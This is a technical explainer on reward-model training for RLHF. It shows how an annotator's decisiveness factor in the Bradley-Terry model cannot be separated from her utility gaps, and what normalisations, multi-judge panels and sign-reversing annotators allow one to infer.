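# Separating annotators' preferences from their decisiveness in reward-model training

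## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for an annotator to be decisive?

A reward model is a program that assigns a number to a piece of text, usually a language model's response to a prompt, as an estimate of how good people would judge it to be. Developers use reward models because nobody has a formula for qualities such as helpfulness or tact, but almost anyone can compare two responses and say which is better. They train the reward model on many such choices, then train the language model further so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one component of today's "post-training", alongside the imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

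A choice between two responses shows which one the annotator prefers, but it gives much less information about how much better she thinks it is. An annotator who would pick response a over response b almost every time may think a is far better, or she may think it is only a little better and choose very consistently. In the standard statistical model behind reward models, how often she picks a depends on the product of the size of the difference she sees and her decisiveness, which is how consistently she acts on that difference.

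### From paired responses to a trained model

In classic RLHF, developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model against that reward model.

Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The record doesn't show whether the annotator cared about the name or the polite caveat, or how much.

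Many labelling interfaces collect more than a choice between A and B. Annotators may mark their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and some early projects used eight points. According to Lambert, however, the most common practice is to reduce these answers to a simple choice before training. Annotators also don't have to be people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as further sources of labels. "Annotator" covers all of them here.

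To build the reward model, engineers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. For each labelled pair they compute the loss

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and adjust the model to make the average loss small. The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, because only differences enter the loss.

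The last step changes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of "policy". The training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the coefficient λ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against a policy that exploits the reward model's errors.

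*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is right for picking the best of several finished responses, but for the objective above, the size of a reward gap matters too. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ, so a larger gap produces a larger change in behaviour. It therefore matters whether the gap came from a strong preference or from the annotator's decisiveness.

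### The Bradley-Terry model with a decisiveness factor

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). In its original form, each contestant has a positive strength, and the probability that a contestant wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For example, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/4. If each contestant's score is the logarithm of its strength, the same probability is σ of the difference between the two scores.

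For comparisons of responses by annotator k, the model with a decisiveness factor is

P_k(a over b) = σ(β_k[u_k(a) − u_k(b)]).

Here u_k(a) is the utility of response a to annotator k, or how good k thinks it is, in units that someone has to choose. The positive number β_k is k's decisiveness. The product inside σ is the choice log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), another way of writing the probability P.

| Choice log-odds | Odds of choosing a | Probability of choosing a |
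|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

An annotator with a utility gap of 2 and a decisiveness of 1 chooses response a 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with a gap of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 4. When decisiveness, β_k, is close to zero, the annotator's choices resemble coin tosses whatever the utilities are. When β_k is very large, the annotator nearly always picks the response with the higher utility, even if the gap is tiny.

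This factor has several names. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ranks language models by the verdicts of other language models, calls it discrimination. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls it the rationality parameter of a "teacher", and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) calls it trust.

### Where the randomness comes from

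An annotator who thinks a better than b may still sometimes choose b. The usual explanation is a random-utility model, in which the annotator perceives u_k(a) + ε_a and u_k(b) + ε_b each time, with independent errors ε, and picks whichever sum is larger. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is hump-shaped with a longer tail on the right. The probability of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t/τ_k)), where τ_k is the scale of the distribution and a larger τ_k means noisier perception.

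The annotator chooses a when ε_b − ε_a is smaller than the utility gap u_k(a) − u_k(b). The difference of two independent Gumbel errors with the same scale follows a logistic distribution, so that it falls below t with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t/τ_k)). Putting the utility gap in place of t gives

P_k(a over b) = σ([u_k(a) − u_k(b)]/τ_k),

which is the formula of the previous section with β_k = 1/τ_k. Halve the noise and decisiveness doubles. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give this derivation with a single τ for all annotators, which they then set to 1 for simplicity. Gaussian errors would lead instead to the model of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, with a slightly different curve.

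The same formula allows another reading. In Sun and colleagues' version, each annotator's answer to a given pair is fixed, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. A probability of 73% then means that 73% of people prefer a, and the noise scale describes how much people differ rather than how consistent each person is. Calling an annotator decisive makes sense only if the noise is in that person's own judgement. The two readings are hard to distinguish with ordinary data, because a given pair usually gets one label from one annotator.

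Ordinary reward-model training omits β_k. The loss uses the two rewards but not the annotator's identity, which is equivalent to setting β_k = 1 for everyone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry reward model from a more general one by explicitly fixing the logistic scale at one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the standard model's assumptions and adds that such assumptions often fail in practice.

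With a single annotator, the 1 is a harmless choice of units. Economists who study consumer choice do the same in their logit model, and Bierlaire's lecture note *Derivation of the logit model* warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot determine it. With many annotators, a shared 1 assumes that they all judge with equal noise, measured in the same units of utility. If they don't, differences in decisiveness end up in the fitted rewards. For example, a reward model fitted separately to each of the two annotators above would give both a reward gap of 2, although their actual gaps are 2 and 0.5.

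### Four sources of apparent decisiveness

Suppose a prompt asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the blood thinner warfarin. Response a, the longer one, warns of bleeding. Response b says the combination is fine. Each of four annotators would pick response a 95% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 3.

The first annotator takes warfarin himself, so the difference between the responses matters a great deal to him. In the formula, this makes his utility gap larger, but his β_k may be quite ordinary. The second is a pharmacist with no personal stake. She sees at once how the two responses differ, so her perception is less noisy and her β_k is high. Xu and colleagues describe language-model judges as differing mainly in this second way, in how well they detect small differences in quality.

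The third annotator has neither a stake nor special training, but he reads both responses to the end while his colleagues skim. Whether attention belongs in β_k depends on how it fails. A tired annotator who reads everything a little less carefully has more noise on every pair, which a lower β_k describes well. One who reads carefully most of the time and now and then clicks the wrong button needs a different model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* places the two side by side. In the second, annotator k reports the label that fits the scores with probability q_k and the reverse otherwise:

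P_k(a over b) = q_k σ(s_a − s_b) + (1 − q_k) σ(s_b − s_a),

where s is a score that all annotators share. With q_k = 0.9 the probability of choosing a never rises above 90%, however bad b is. With a low but positive β_k it still climbs towards 100% as the gap grows. Very easy pairs can therefore help to distinguish carelessness of this sort from dull perception, at least if the shared scores are right.

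The fourth annotator always picks the longer response, apart from occasional slips, without considering bleeding. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting among the known biases of preference data, along with prefix bias, in which the opening of a response disproportionately affects the choice. Such rules are easy to apply consistently and can produce very high log-odds without any judgement of quality. Estimating β_k does not solve this problem by itself. Xu and colleagues caution that their factor measures discrimination relative to the ranking their model has estimated, not correctness. If most judges in a pool favoured length, the estimated ranking would favour it too, and the judge who followed the rule most rigidly could appear to be the most discriminating.

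On this one pair, the four annotators would produce the same labels, and separate reward models trained on each annotator's labels would learn the same reward gap of 3. Which annotator should count for more is an ethical question, and the labels don't determine the answer.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable when the probabilities of the observable outcomes determine it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. A car's speed, for example, can't be identified from its odometer alone. If the odometer shows that the car has travelled 120 kilometres since the morning, it may have driven for two hours at 60 kilometres an hour or for three hours at 40. A more precise odometer would give a better measurement of the distance, but we would still need a clock to work out the speed.

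Having too little data is a different problem from being unable to separate an annotator's decisiveness from her utility gap. Suppose her true choice log-odds for a pair are 2, and she could judge the pair afresh as often as asked. After 100 judgements, a 95% confidence interval for the log-odds would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.8, and after 10,000, from about 1.94 to 2.06. More judgements can make the estimate of the product of decisiveness and utility gap as precise as we like, but they leave the two factors as uncertain as they were at the start.

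Even in the plain Bradley-Terry model, the overall level of the utilities is never identifiable, because only the differences between them matter. Statisticians fix the level by convention, either making the utilities sum to zero or setting one item's utility to zero, as Fang and colleagues describe. This convention, called a normalisation, is harmless because nothing of interest depends on the level.

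Other cases are more serious. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies judges whose verdicts depend on both an answer's quality and some other measured feature of it. The win rates determine the gap between two answers' total scores, but if every answer has its own unknown quality, they cannot show how much of that gap is quality and how much is bias. A numerical check found 32 parameters but only 30 independent directions in which the data could inform them. One of the two missing directions was the overall level, which is harmless, and the other was the split between quality and bias. In a paired design, where the same underlying content appeared with different values of the feature, only the overall level remained undetermined. Collecting more verdicts under the original design would not have separated quality from bias.

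Reward-model data are also scarce in the ordinary sense. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public arena that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one. Nobody directly observes a probability such as 88% for a particular annotator and pair. The reward model must estimate it from other responses with similar features, and more labels do improve that estimate.

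If the model's assumptions about the annotators are wrong, more labels can also make its confidence intervals less reliable. Xu and colleagues simulated judges who differed in how sharply they discriminated between items, then fitted the standard model, which gives every judge a factor of 1, to 500 artificial datasets at each sample size. The model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew with the number of comparisons because the intervals narrowed around estimates that stayed biased.

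## Can one annotator's preferences be separated from their decisiveness?

Pairwise choices alone cannot separate an annotator's preferences from her decisiveness. However many comparisons she makes, strong preferences with low decisiveness explain her choices as well as weak preferences with high decisiveness. But if the assumed noise has the right form, her choices reveal the relative sizes of her utility gaps as well as her ranking.

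### The proof

Take one annotator with utilities u and decisiveness β. Pick any positive number c and any number d, replace every utility u(a) by cu(a) + d, and replace β by β/c. The new choice log-odds are

(β/c)[(cu(a) + d) − (cu(b) + d)] = (β/c) × c[u(a) − u(b)] = β[u(a) − u(b)].

The d disappears in the subtraction and the two c's cancel, so the log-odds and choice probability of every pair stay the same. For example, an annotator with a utility gap of 2 and a β of 0.5 has log-odds of 1 and picks the better response 73% of the time. With c = 1/4, the gap becomes 0.5 and β becomes 2, and she still picks it 73% of the time.

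Nothing else is ambiguous. Suppose that (u, β) and (u′, β′) give the same probability for every pair. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the log-odds must agree too. For any response a and a fixed reference response x,

β[u(a) − u(x)] = β′[u′(a) − u′(x)],

and therefore u′(a) = (β/β′)u(a) + a constant. That is the same replacement again, with c = β/β′.

Repeated judgements of one pair can identify only the product of β and the gap. If the annotator judges a pair n times and picks a in m of those judgements, the likelihood is proportional to p^m(1 − p)^(n−m), where p = σ(β × gap). All combinations of β and gap with the same product therefore have the same likelihood, whatever n is.

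Asking the annotator to compare more pairs doesn't help either. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but nine utility gaps determine all the others, so the 45 log-odds contain only nine independent numbers. There are ten unknowns, the nine gaps and β. An eleventh response adds ten pairs but only one independent number, and it also adds one unknown, so the data remain one number short.

Researchers often deal with this by ignoring β. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, leave the temperature (1/β) out of their main formulas because scaling the reward has the same effect. To test how well a known reward function explains people's choices, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries a list of positive scaling factors on the reward and keeps the best fit. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing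 Coefficients*, instead fix the units by convention, making a user's weights on several rewards sum to one.

### What the choices do determine

Because β is positive, the log-odds have the same sign as the utility gap, so the choices determine the annotator's ranking. They also determine the ratio of any two gaps, since β cancels when we divide one pair's log-odds by another's. If her log-odds are 1 on one pair and 3 on another, the second gap is three times the first. Similarly, if the temperature rose three times as much this week as last week in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit, even though a day that is twice as hot as the day before in Celsius is not twice as hot in Fahrenheit.

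These ratios can matter for decisions. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, with equal chances of losing 10 and of winning some amount w. The gamble is worth taking if w is above 10. An annotator who compares single outcomes and never makes a mistake will prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether w is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from her choices which action is better. We can learn more from a noisy annotator. With β = 0.1 and w = 11, she picks the win over the safe outcome 75% of the time and the safe outcome over the loss 73% of the time. With w = 9, the first figure falls to 71%. We can therefore decide whether to gamble without knowing β, by checking whether the first percentage is higher than the second. This assumes that the utility behind her noisy choices is also the one we should average over the gamble's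 outcomes.

Whether the missing scale matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat the ambiguity as harmless if every change to the reward that leaves the data the same also leaves the intended result the same. Picking the best of several responses meets this condition, but training a policy with a KL penalty doesn't, because the result depends on the size of the rewards relative to the KL coefficient λ. A developer with one annotator can make up for an unknown c by adjusting λ until the policy behaves well. If several annotators have different values of c, a single λ can't correct for all of them.

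The level d could also differ between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, notes that utilities are comparable only between items connected by a chain of comparisons, and annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt. In that case, their choices don't show whether a good answer about chemistry is better than a mediocre poem. A reward model ranks the two using features they have in common.

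### If decisiveness varies from pair to pair

The ratios are meaningful only if β is the same for both pairs. Standard reward learning assumes it is, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out before proposing to adjust β. But an annotator may read some pairs closely and skim others. Log-odds of 3 for one pair and 1 for another could then reflect her attention as much as her preferences.

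*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) checks whether β is constant by adding up the log-odds of choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a among three responses. With a constant β the sum is zero, because each utility enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1 except for the pair of a and c, where it is 0.5 because the annotator skims them, the three log-odds are 1, 1 and −1. Their sum is 1, so no set of rewards can reproduce them.

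Ordinary reward-model data rarely allow this check, since each response typically appears in just one comparison. Passing it also would not rule out a steady leaning towards concise answers or familiar formats, because such a leaning is mathematically the same as a utility. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* concludes that without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and such default leanings fit the same choices.

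A less drastic assumption is that decisiveness varies between prompts but not within them. The proof above then applies to each prompt separately. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that scaling a prompt's reward gaps and its noise together leaves every comparison score unchanged, so the scale can't be determined unless some margin is known. Ratios of reward gaps would still be meaningful within a prompt, but not between prompts.

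### How the ratios depend on the noise curve

The claim that log-odds of 3 mean three times the gap also relies on logistic noise. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, we find the gap behind a probability P by looking up the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability P. That value is 0.616 for 73.1% and 1.670 for 95.3%, a ratio of 2.7. The logistic curve gives a ratio of exactly 3 for the same two probabilities.

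| Probability of choosing the better response | Gap under logistic noise | Gap under normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 88.1% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 95.3% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 99.3% | 5 | 4.0 |

Both columns use the gap at 73.1% as their unit. Both curves rank the gaps in the same order, and they give nearly the same ratios when choices are fairly uncertain. They differ most for near-unanimous choices, because large errors are more common under the logistic curve, so it takes a larger gap to make reversals equally rare.

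In principle, choices can show which curve is right. If an annotator picks a over b and b over c 73.1% of the time each, she should pick a over c 88.1% of the time if the noise is logistic and 89.1% if it is normal. To tell these apart with 95% confidence, we would need nearly 4,000 independent judgements of that one pair, even if we knew the other two probabilities exactly. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is used because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient, citing work on rating chess players, which is weak evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

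Changing the curve doesn't reveal the scale either, because the proof only requires that the choice probability depend on β times the gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for normal noise when the reward model also learns the variance.

### Annotators who never contradict a scoring rule

So far we have assumed that the choice probabilities are known. With a finite number of labels, even the product of β and the utility gap may have no finite estimate. Suppose an annotator judges one pair ten times and picks a every time. If z is the log-odds of picking a, the total loss is 10 ln(1 + e^(−z)). This is 0.49 at z = 3, 0.02 at z = 6 and 0.0005 at z = 10. It keeps falling as z grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, although the annotator's true log-odds might well be 3.

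The plain Bradley-Terry model has a finite and unique estimate exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Ford proved this in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) restates it. Reward-model data with one label per pair fail this condition because the losing response never wins a comparison.

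Reward models avoid the problem by computing rewards from features that many responses share. But the problem returns if some weighting of those features gives the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one in every comparison. Statisticians call such data linearly separable. Each time the weights double, every gap in reward widens and the loss falls. This can happen even if the annotator isn't perfectly consistent, because with few labels and many features, some weighting may fit all of her choices by luck.

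A common remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple ρ of the sum of squared weights to the loss. The fit then has a finite solution, but its size depends on ρ and on the number of labels. With a single feature that always differs by 1 in favour of the chosen response, the fitted weight z minimises n ln(1 + e^(−z)) + ρz², where n is the number of labels. With ρ = 0.5, the solution is z = 2.1 for 20 labels, 3.9 for 200 and 5.8 for 2,000. An annotator who labels more pairs would therefore appear more decisive, even if her behaviour had not changed. Keeping 20 labels and reducing ρ to 0.05 also gives a weight of 3.9.

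Without a penalty, the size of z depends on when training stops. Gradient descent increases z at a rate proportional to n/(1 + e^z), which shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero. Once z is large, it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to z.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* provides a realistic example. Its simulation gives each artificial annotator a weight for each of six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Each annotator compares 20 pairs of answers to questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. The estimation step finds the weights that minimise the usual loss plus an L2 penalty with ρ = 0.5. The paper includes the penalty because 20 choices can be linearly separable, in which case the unpenalised estimate would diverge.

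The estimated rewards put 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true rewards, depending on which century's values the annotators were meant to represent. That is good evidence for using the weights to rank responses, which is all the method needs, because each simulated juror submits only a ranking to a vote. The paper notes that the length of the weight vector plays the role of rationality in the fit, and then disregards the length. This is sensible given how the length arises, and it would be a mistake to read a longer vector as a sign that a juror cares more.

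The penalty also makes the predictions depend on the value we choose for β, so setting it to 1 is no longer just a choice of units. Knox and colleagues warn that when a loss contains other terms, scaling the reward may affect those terms too. Assuming β = 2 would change the predicted probabilities exactly as dividing ρ by four would. Estimating β together with the weights doesn't fix this. Shrinking the weights and raising β in proportion leaves every prediction the same but reduces the penalty, so shrinking them further would always lower the loss.

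### The same ambiguity in games

Economists and computer scientists meet this problem when they try to infer what players want from how they play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(expected payoff/τ), where the temperature τ corresponds to 1/β. The payoffs are weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights θ. Multiplying θ and τ by the same number leaves play unchanged, so nearly rational players in a low-stakes game look just like erratic players in a high-stakes one.

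The opponent's behaviour adds equations but does not provide the missing information. In each equation, τ times the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals a weighted sum of the entries of θ. The equation therefore still holds if we multiply θ and τ by the same positive number.

Virk and colleagues assume that the length of the vector θ is known and set it to 1. They estimate θ/τ by least squares, then choose τ so that θ has length 1. They prove that this determines both θ and τ exactly when the equations are rich enough to determine every feature's weight relative to the others and the players do not choose all actions equally often.

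In simulations with a true temperature of 2, their method had an average error in θ of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for an existing method that was given the correct temperature. The existing method's error rose to 0.50 when it assumed a temperature of 1, and to 1.04 when it assumed 4. These errors are almost exactly what we would expect from the scale ambiguity. The true θ has length 1, so halving the assumed temperature halves the estimate and produces an error of 0.5, while doubling the temperature doubles the estimate and produces an error of 1.

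The new method did well without knowing the temperature, but only because it was given the true length of θ, which would also be unknown for real players. Virk and colleagues then tested assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The relative weights of the features remained accurate throughout, while the estimated temperature rose and fell in proportion to the assumed length.

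## Can annotators who share one preference be compared in decisiveness?

If two annotators have the same utilities, we can tell from their choices how decisive one is relative to the other. Suppose the first picks response a over response b 73% of the time and the second picks a 88% of the time. Their log-odds are 1 and 2, and each is that annotator's β times the same utility gap. The gap cancels when we divide one by the other, so the second annotator is twice as decisive whatever units we use for utility. We still can't tell whether the gap is 1 and the β's are 1 and 2, or the gap is 10 and the β's are 0.1 and 0.2.

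### The identifiability theorem

Xu and colleagues prove the general result for any number of judges who share one utility function u:

P_k(a over b) = σ(β_k[u(a) − u(b)]), with every β_k positive.

If (u, β) and (u′, β′) give the same probability for every pair and every judge, then there are numbers c > 0 and d such that u′(a) = cu(a) + d for every item a, and β′_k = β_k/c for every judge k. Because c is the same for every judge, the ratios between the judges' β values are identifiable.

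The proof starts from the result for a single annotator, which gives u′ = c_k u + d_k for judge k and u′ = c_l u + d_l for judge l. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(c_k − c_l)u(a) + (d_k − d_l) = 0 for every item a.

If at least two items have different utilities, this is possible only when c_k = c_l and d_k = d_l. If all items have the same utility, every judge chooses either item in a pair with probability 1/2, and the choices contain no information about the β's.

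To fix c and d, Xu and colleagues make the utilities sum to zero and the logarithms of the β's sum to zero, which sets the geometric mean of the β's to 1. For the two annotators above, this gives β's of 0.71 and 1.41 and a utility gap of 1.41. The unit of utility depends on who is on the panel. If a third annotator joins who barely reads the responses and picks response a 50.25% of the time, with log-odds of 0.01, the utility gap falls to 0.27 and the first two β's rise to 3.7 and 7.4. Their ratio is still 2, but if a developer used the normalised utilities as rewards, adding this annotator would shrink every reward about fivefold.

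### Simulated judges

Xu and colleagues simulated panels ranging from 5 judges of 10 items to 20 judges of 100 items. In most of them, the logarithms of the β's came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the more decisive of two randomly chosen judges typically has 2.6 times the β of the other. The mean squared error of both the utilities and the logarithms of the β's fell at close to the theoretical rate of 1/T, where T is the number of comparisons, so doubling the data roughly halved it. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true utilities about 95% of the time, unlike the plain Bradley-Terry intervals described earlier.

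However, the plain model may still rank the items correctly. The simulations drew nearly all judges and pairs uniformly at random. In such a balanced design, the plain model ranks items by their number of wins, and an item with higher utility should win more often on average with every judge. With enough data, the ranking would be right and the remaining errors would be in the sizes of the gaps between items. These errors matter little for a leaderboard, but they are more serious for a reward model whose gaps determine how far a policy moves. The ranking can also be wrong if the sharpest judges see only certain items.

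### Language models as judges

The same study also used real comparisons. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. Ten language models judged the answers again, and Xu and colleagues correlated the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.996 when they estimated a β for each judge and 0.970 when they did not. Estimating the β's also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though its lead over Anthropic's Claude-v1 was only 0.003, with confidence intervals of about 0.2 on either side.

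A second test used six judges that the researchers considered weak and two that they considered strong. Estimating β raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from the same β-weighted model fitted to all of the data, which biased the test in favour of estimating β. The two strong judges received the highest β's, 3.5 and 2.9, but a large Qwen model that the researchers had considered weak received 2.8.

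Xu and colleagues also report that their β-weighted model gives narrower confidence intervals. On a new dataset of 45 language models, the average width was 0.185, compared with 0.211 for the plain model. But the two models measure utility in different units. The best and worst scores were 1.84 apart in the β-weighted model and 2.21 apart in the plain one, so the average interval covered about 10% of the range in both. On Chatbot Arena, the β-weighted model's intervals were wider relative to the range, at 20% compared with 14%.

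The researchers also tested whether a judge's β is stable. They estimated it for the same 20 judges on two sets of questions, MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, and the two sets of estimates were strongly correlated. The table shows two judges that fit this pattern fairly well and two that don't.

| Judge | β on MT-Bench | β on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.82 | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.80 | 1.30 |
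| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Mixtral appears almost nine times as decisive as Llama 4 Scout on the first set, but Llama 4 Scout appears almost seven times as decisive as Mixtral on the second. The published estimates have no confidence intervals, so part of this reversal may be chance. If it is real, one fixed value per judge cannot describe their decisiveness on both sets. Xu and colleagues also fitted a version in which each judge's β depends on the length of the question. Some judges became more discriminating on longer questions and others less, but the ranking of the 45 models hardly changed.

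### Choosing whom to ask

Differences in decisiveness can be useful when a system can choose its annotators. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study a system that must decide at each step whether to act on what it knows or ask a "teacher" to compare two items, and which teacher to ask. The teachers share one utility function but differ in β and in how much their answers cost.

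In one of their examples, a program recommends conferences to a doctoral student who finds application papers worth 8, benchmark papers worth 5 and theory papers worth 1. One conference offers mostly application papers and another mostly benchmark papers. The first is the better recommendation if application papers are worth 8, but the second would be better if they were worth 6. A professor with a β of 50 would choose application papers over benchmark papers practically every time in either case, so her answers can't show whether the value is 8 or 6. A professor with a β of 0.01 chooses application papers 50.75% of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.25% of the time if they are worth 6.

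Freedman and colleagues point out that the noisier professor can therefore be the more informative one. But in this example, we would need about 38,000 of his answers to tell the two cases apart with 95% confidence. A professor with a β of 0.5 would have choice rates of 82% and 62%, and about 24 of her answers would be enough. In general, if we know an annotator's β, her answers are most informative about the size of a gap when she picks the better item about 92% of the time.

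The calculation only works if we know β in the same units as the utilities. Freedman and colleagues prove that a simple learning procedure recovers the true utilities in the limit of unlimited queries, but the procedure needs the teachers' β's as input because it estimates each utility gap by dividing the log-odds by β. If we know neither the gap nor the β's, each teacher's β is that teacher's log-odds divided by an unknown gap. Since the gap is the same for every teacher, we can determine the β's only up to a common factor, as in Xu and colleagues' theorem.

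### Annotators who reverse the ranking

So far every β has been positive, but an annotator who misreads the instructions and consistently marks the worse response has a negative β. Suppose three annotators choose a over b with log-odds of 2 and a fourth has log-odds of −2. Response a may be better, with the fourth annotator reversing her labels, or b may be better, with the other three reversing theirs. Multiplying all the utilities and all the β's by −1 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so more labels of the same kind can't settle which is true. Xu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring positive β's, so the closest their model can get to the fourth annotator is a β near zero.

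*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* allows β to be positive or negative. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a reward for the behaviour of simulated robots together with a β for each annotator. To fix the scale, it uses the tanh function to keep each β between −1 and 1, then divides by the largest absolute value. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the choice probabilities then determine the reward and the βs, except for an additive constant in the reward and the overall sign.

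The majority of annotators determines the sign during training. All annotators start with the same positive β and all behaviours start with a reward of zero, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry step in which every annotator counts equally. If reliable annotators outnumber those who reverse their labels, the reward starts to move in the right direction. β then stays positive for annotators who agree with the reward and turns negative for those who consistently disagree.

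In simulations, this procedure found the correct sign in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one who reversed, but never with one reliable annotator and three who reversed. Across panels of ten, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversing ones, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal. With three reliable annotators and one who reversed, the success rate fell to 36% when the reward function began with large random gaps instead of zeros, because the initial direction was arbitrary and the procedure often kept it.

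In the robot experiments, learning the correct sign for each annotator improved performance. On a sweeping task with three reliable annotators and one who reversed, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%. PEBBLE, an earlier method that gives all labels equal weight, stayed near zero, and RIME, which tries to filter out bad labels, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. Consistent reversal can be more useful than noise. On a walking task with only 500 comparisons, a panel with two reliable annotators, two who chose at random and one who reversed led to a return of 533. Replacing the reversing annotator with a third who chose at random reduced the return to 263.

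All of these annotators were simulated, and the robots had a known goal. When people disagree, "reliable" in this method means little more than agreeing with the majority. An annotator with a settled minority opinion could receive a negative β, and the method would then treat her vote for b as evidence for a.

### Annotators who label different pairs

The comparison at the start of this section used a pair that both annotators had judged. The theorem in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* requires any two annotators either to share a pair with unequal rewards or to be linked by a chain of annotators in which each shares such a pair with the next.

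This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose the first annotator has log-odds of 1 for a over b and 0.5 for b over c, while the second has judged only a against c, with log-odds of 3. The gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so the first annotator's log-odds for that pair would be 1.5. The second annotator is twice as decisive, although the two have judged no pair in common. If the second had instead judged two unrelated responses, d and e, we could not compare the annotators' decisiveness.

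How comparisons are distributed across pairs also matters when the data are sufficient in principle. Xu and colleagues kept the total number of comparisons among their 45 models fixed but concentrated them on fewer pairs. When they used just enough pairs to connect all the models (4.4% of pairs), the ranking had a correlation of only 0.61 with the ranking from the full design. With 8.9% of pairs, the correlation was above 0.8.

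In reward-model data, each pair of responses usually goes to one annotator, so comparisons between annotators must rely on features that different responses share. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each annotator's pairs vary enough in all of them, each annotator's labels determine the weight vector multiplied by that annotator's β. Because the annotators share the same weights, the ratio of the lengths of two annotators' vectors is the ratio of their β's. This is not guaranteed when the reward is a neural network. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* says that sharing a network between annotators helps training, but does not claim that it makes the β's identifiable.

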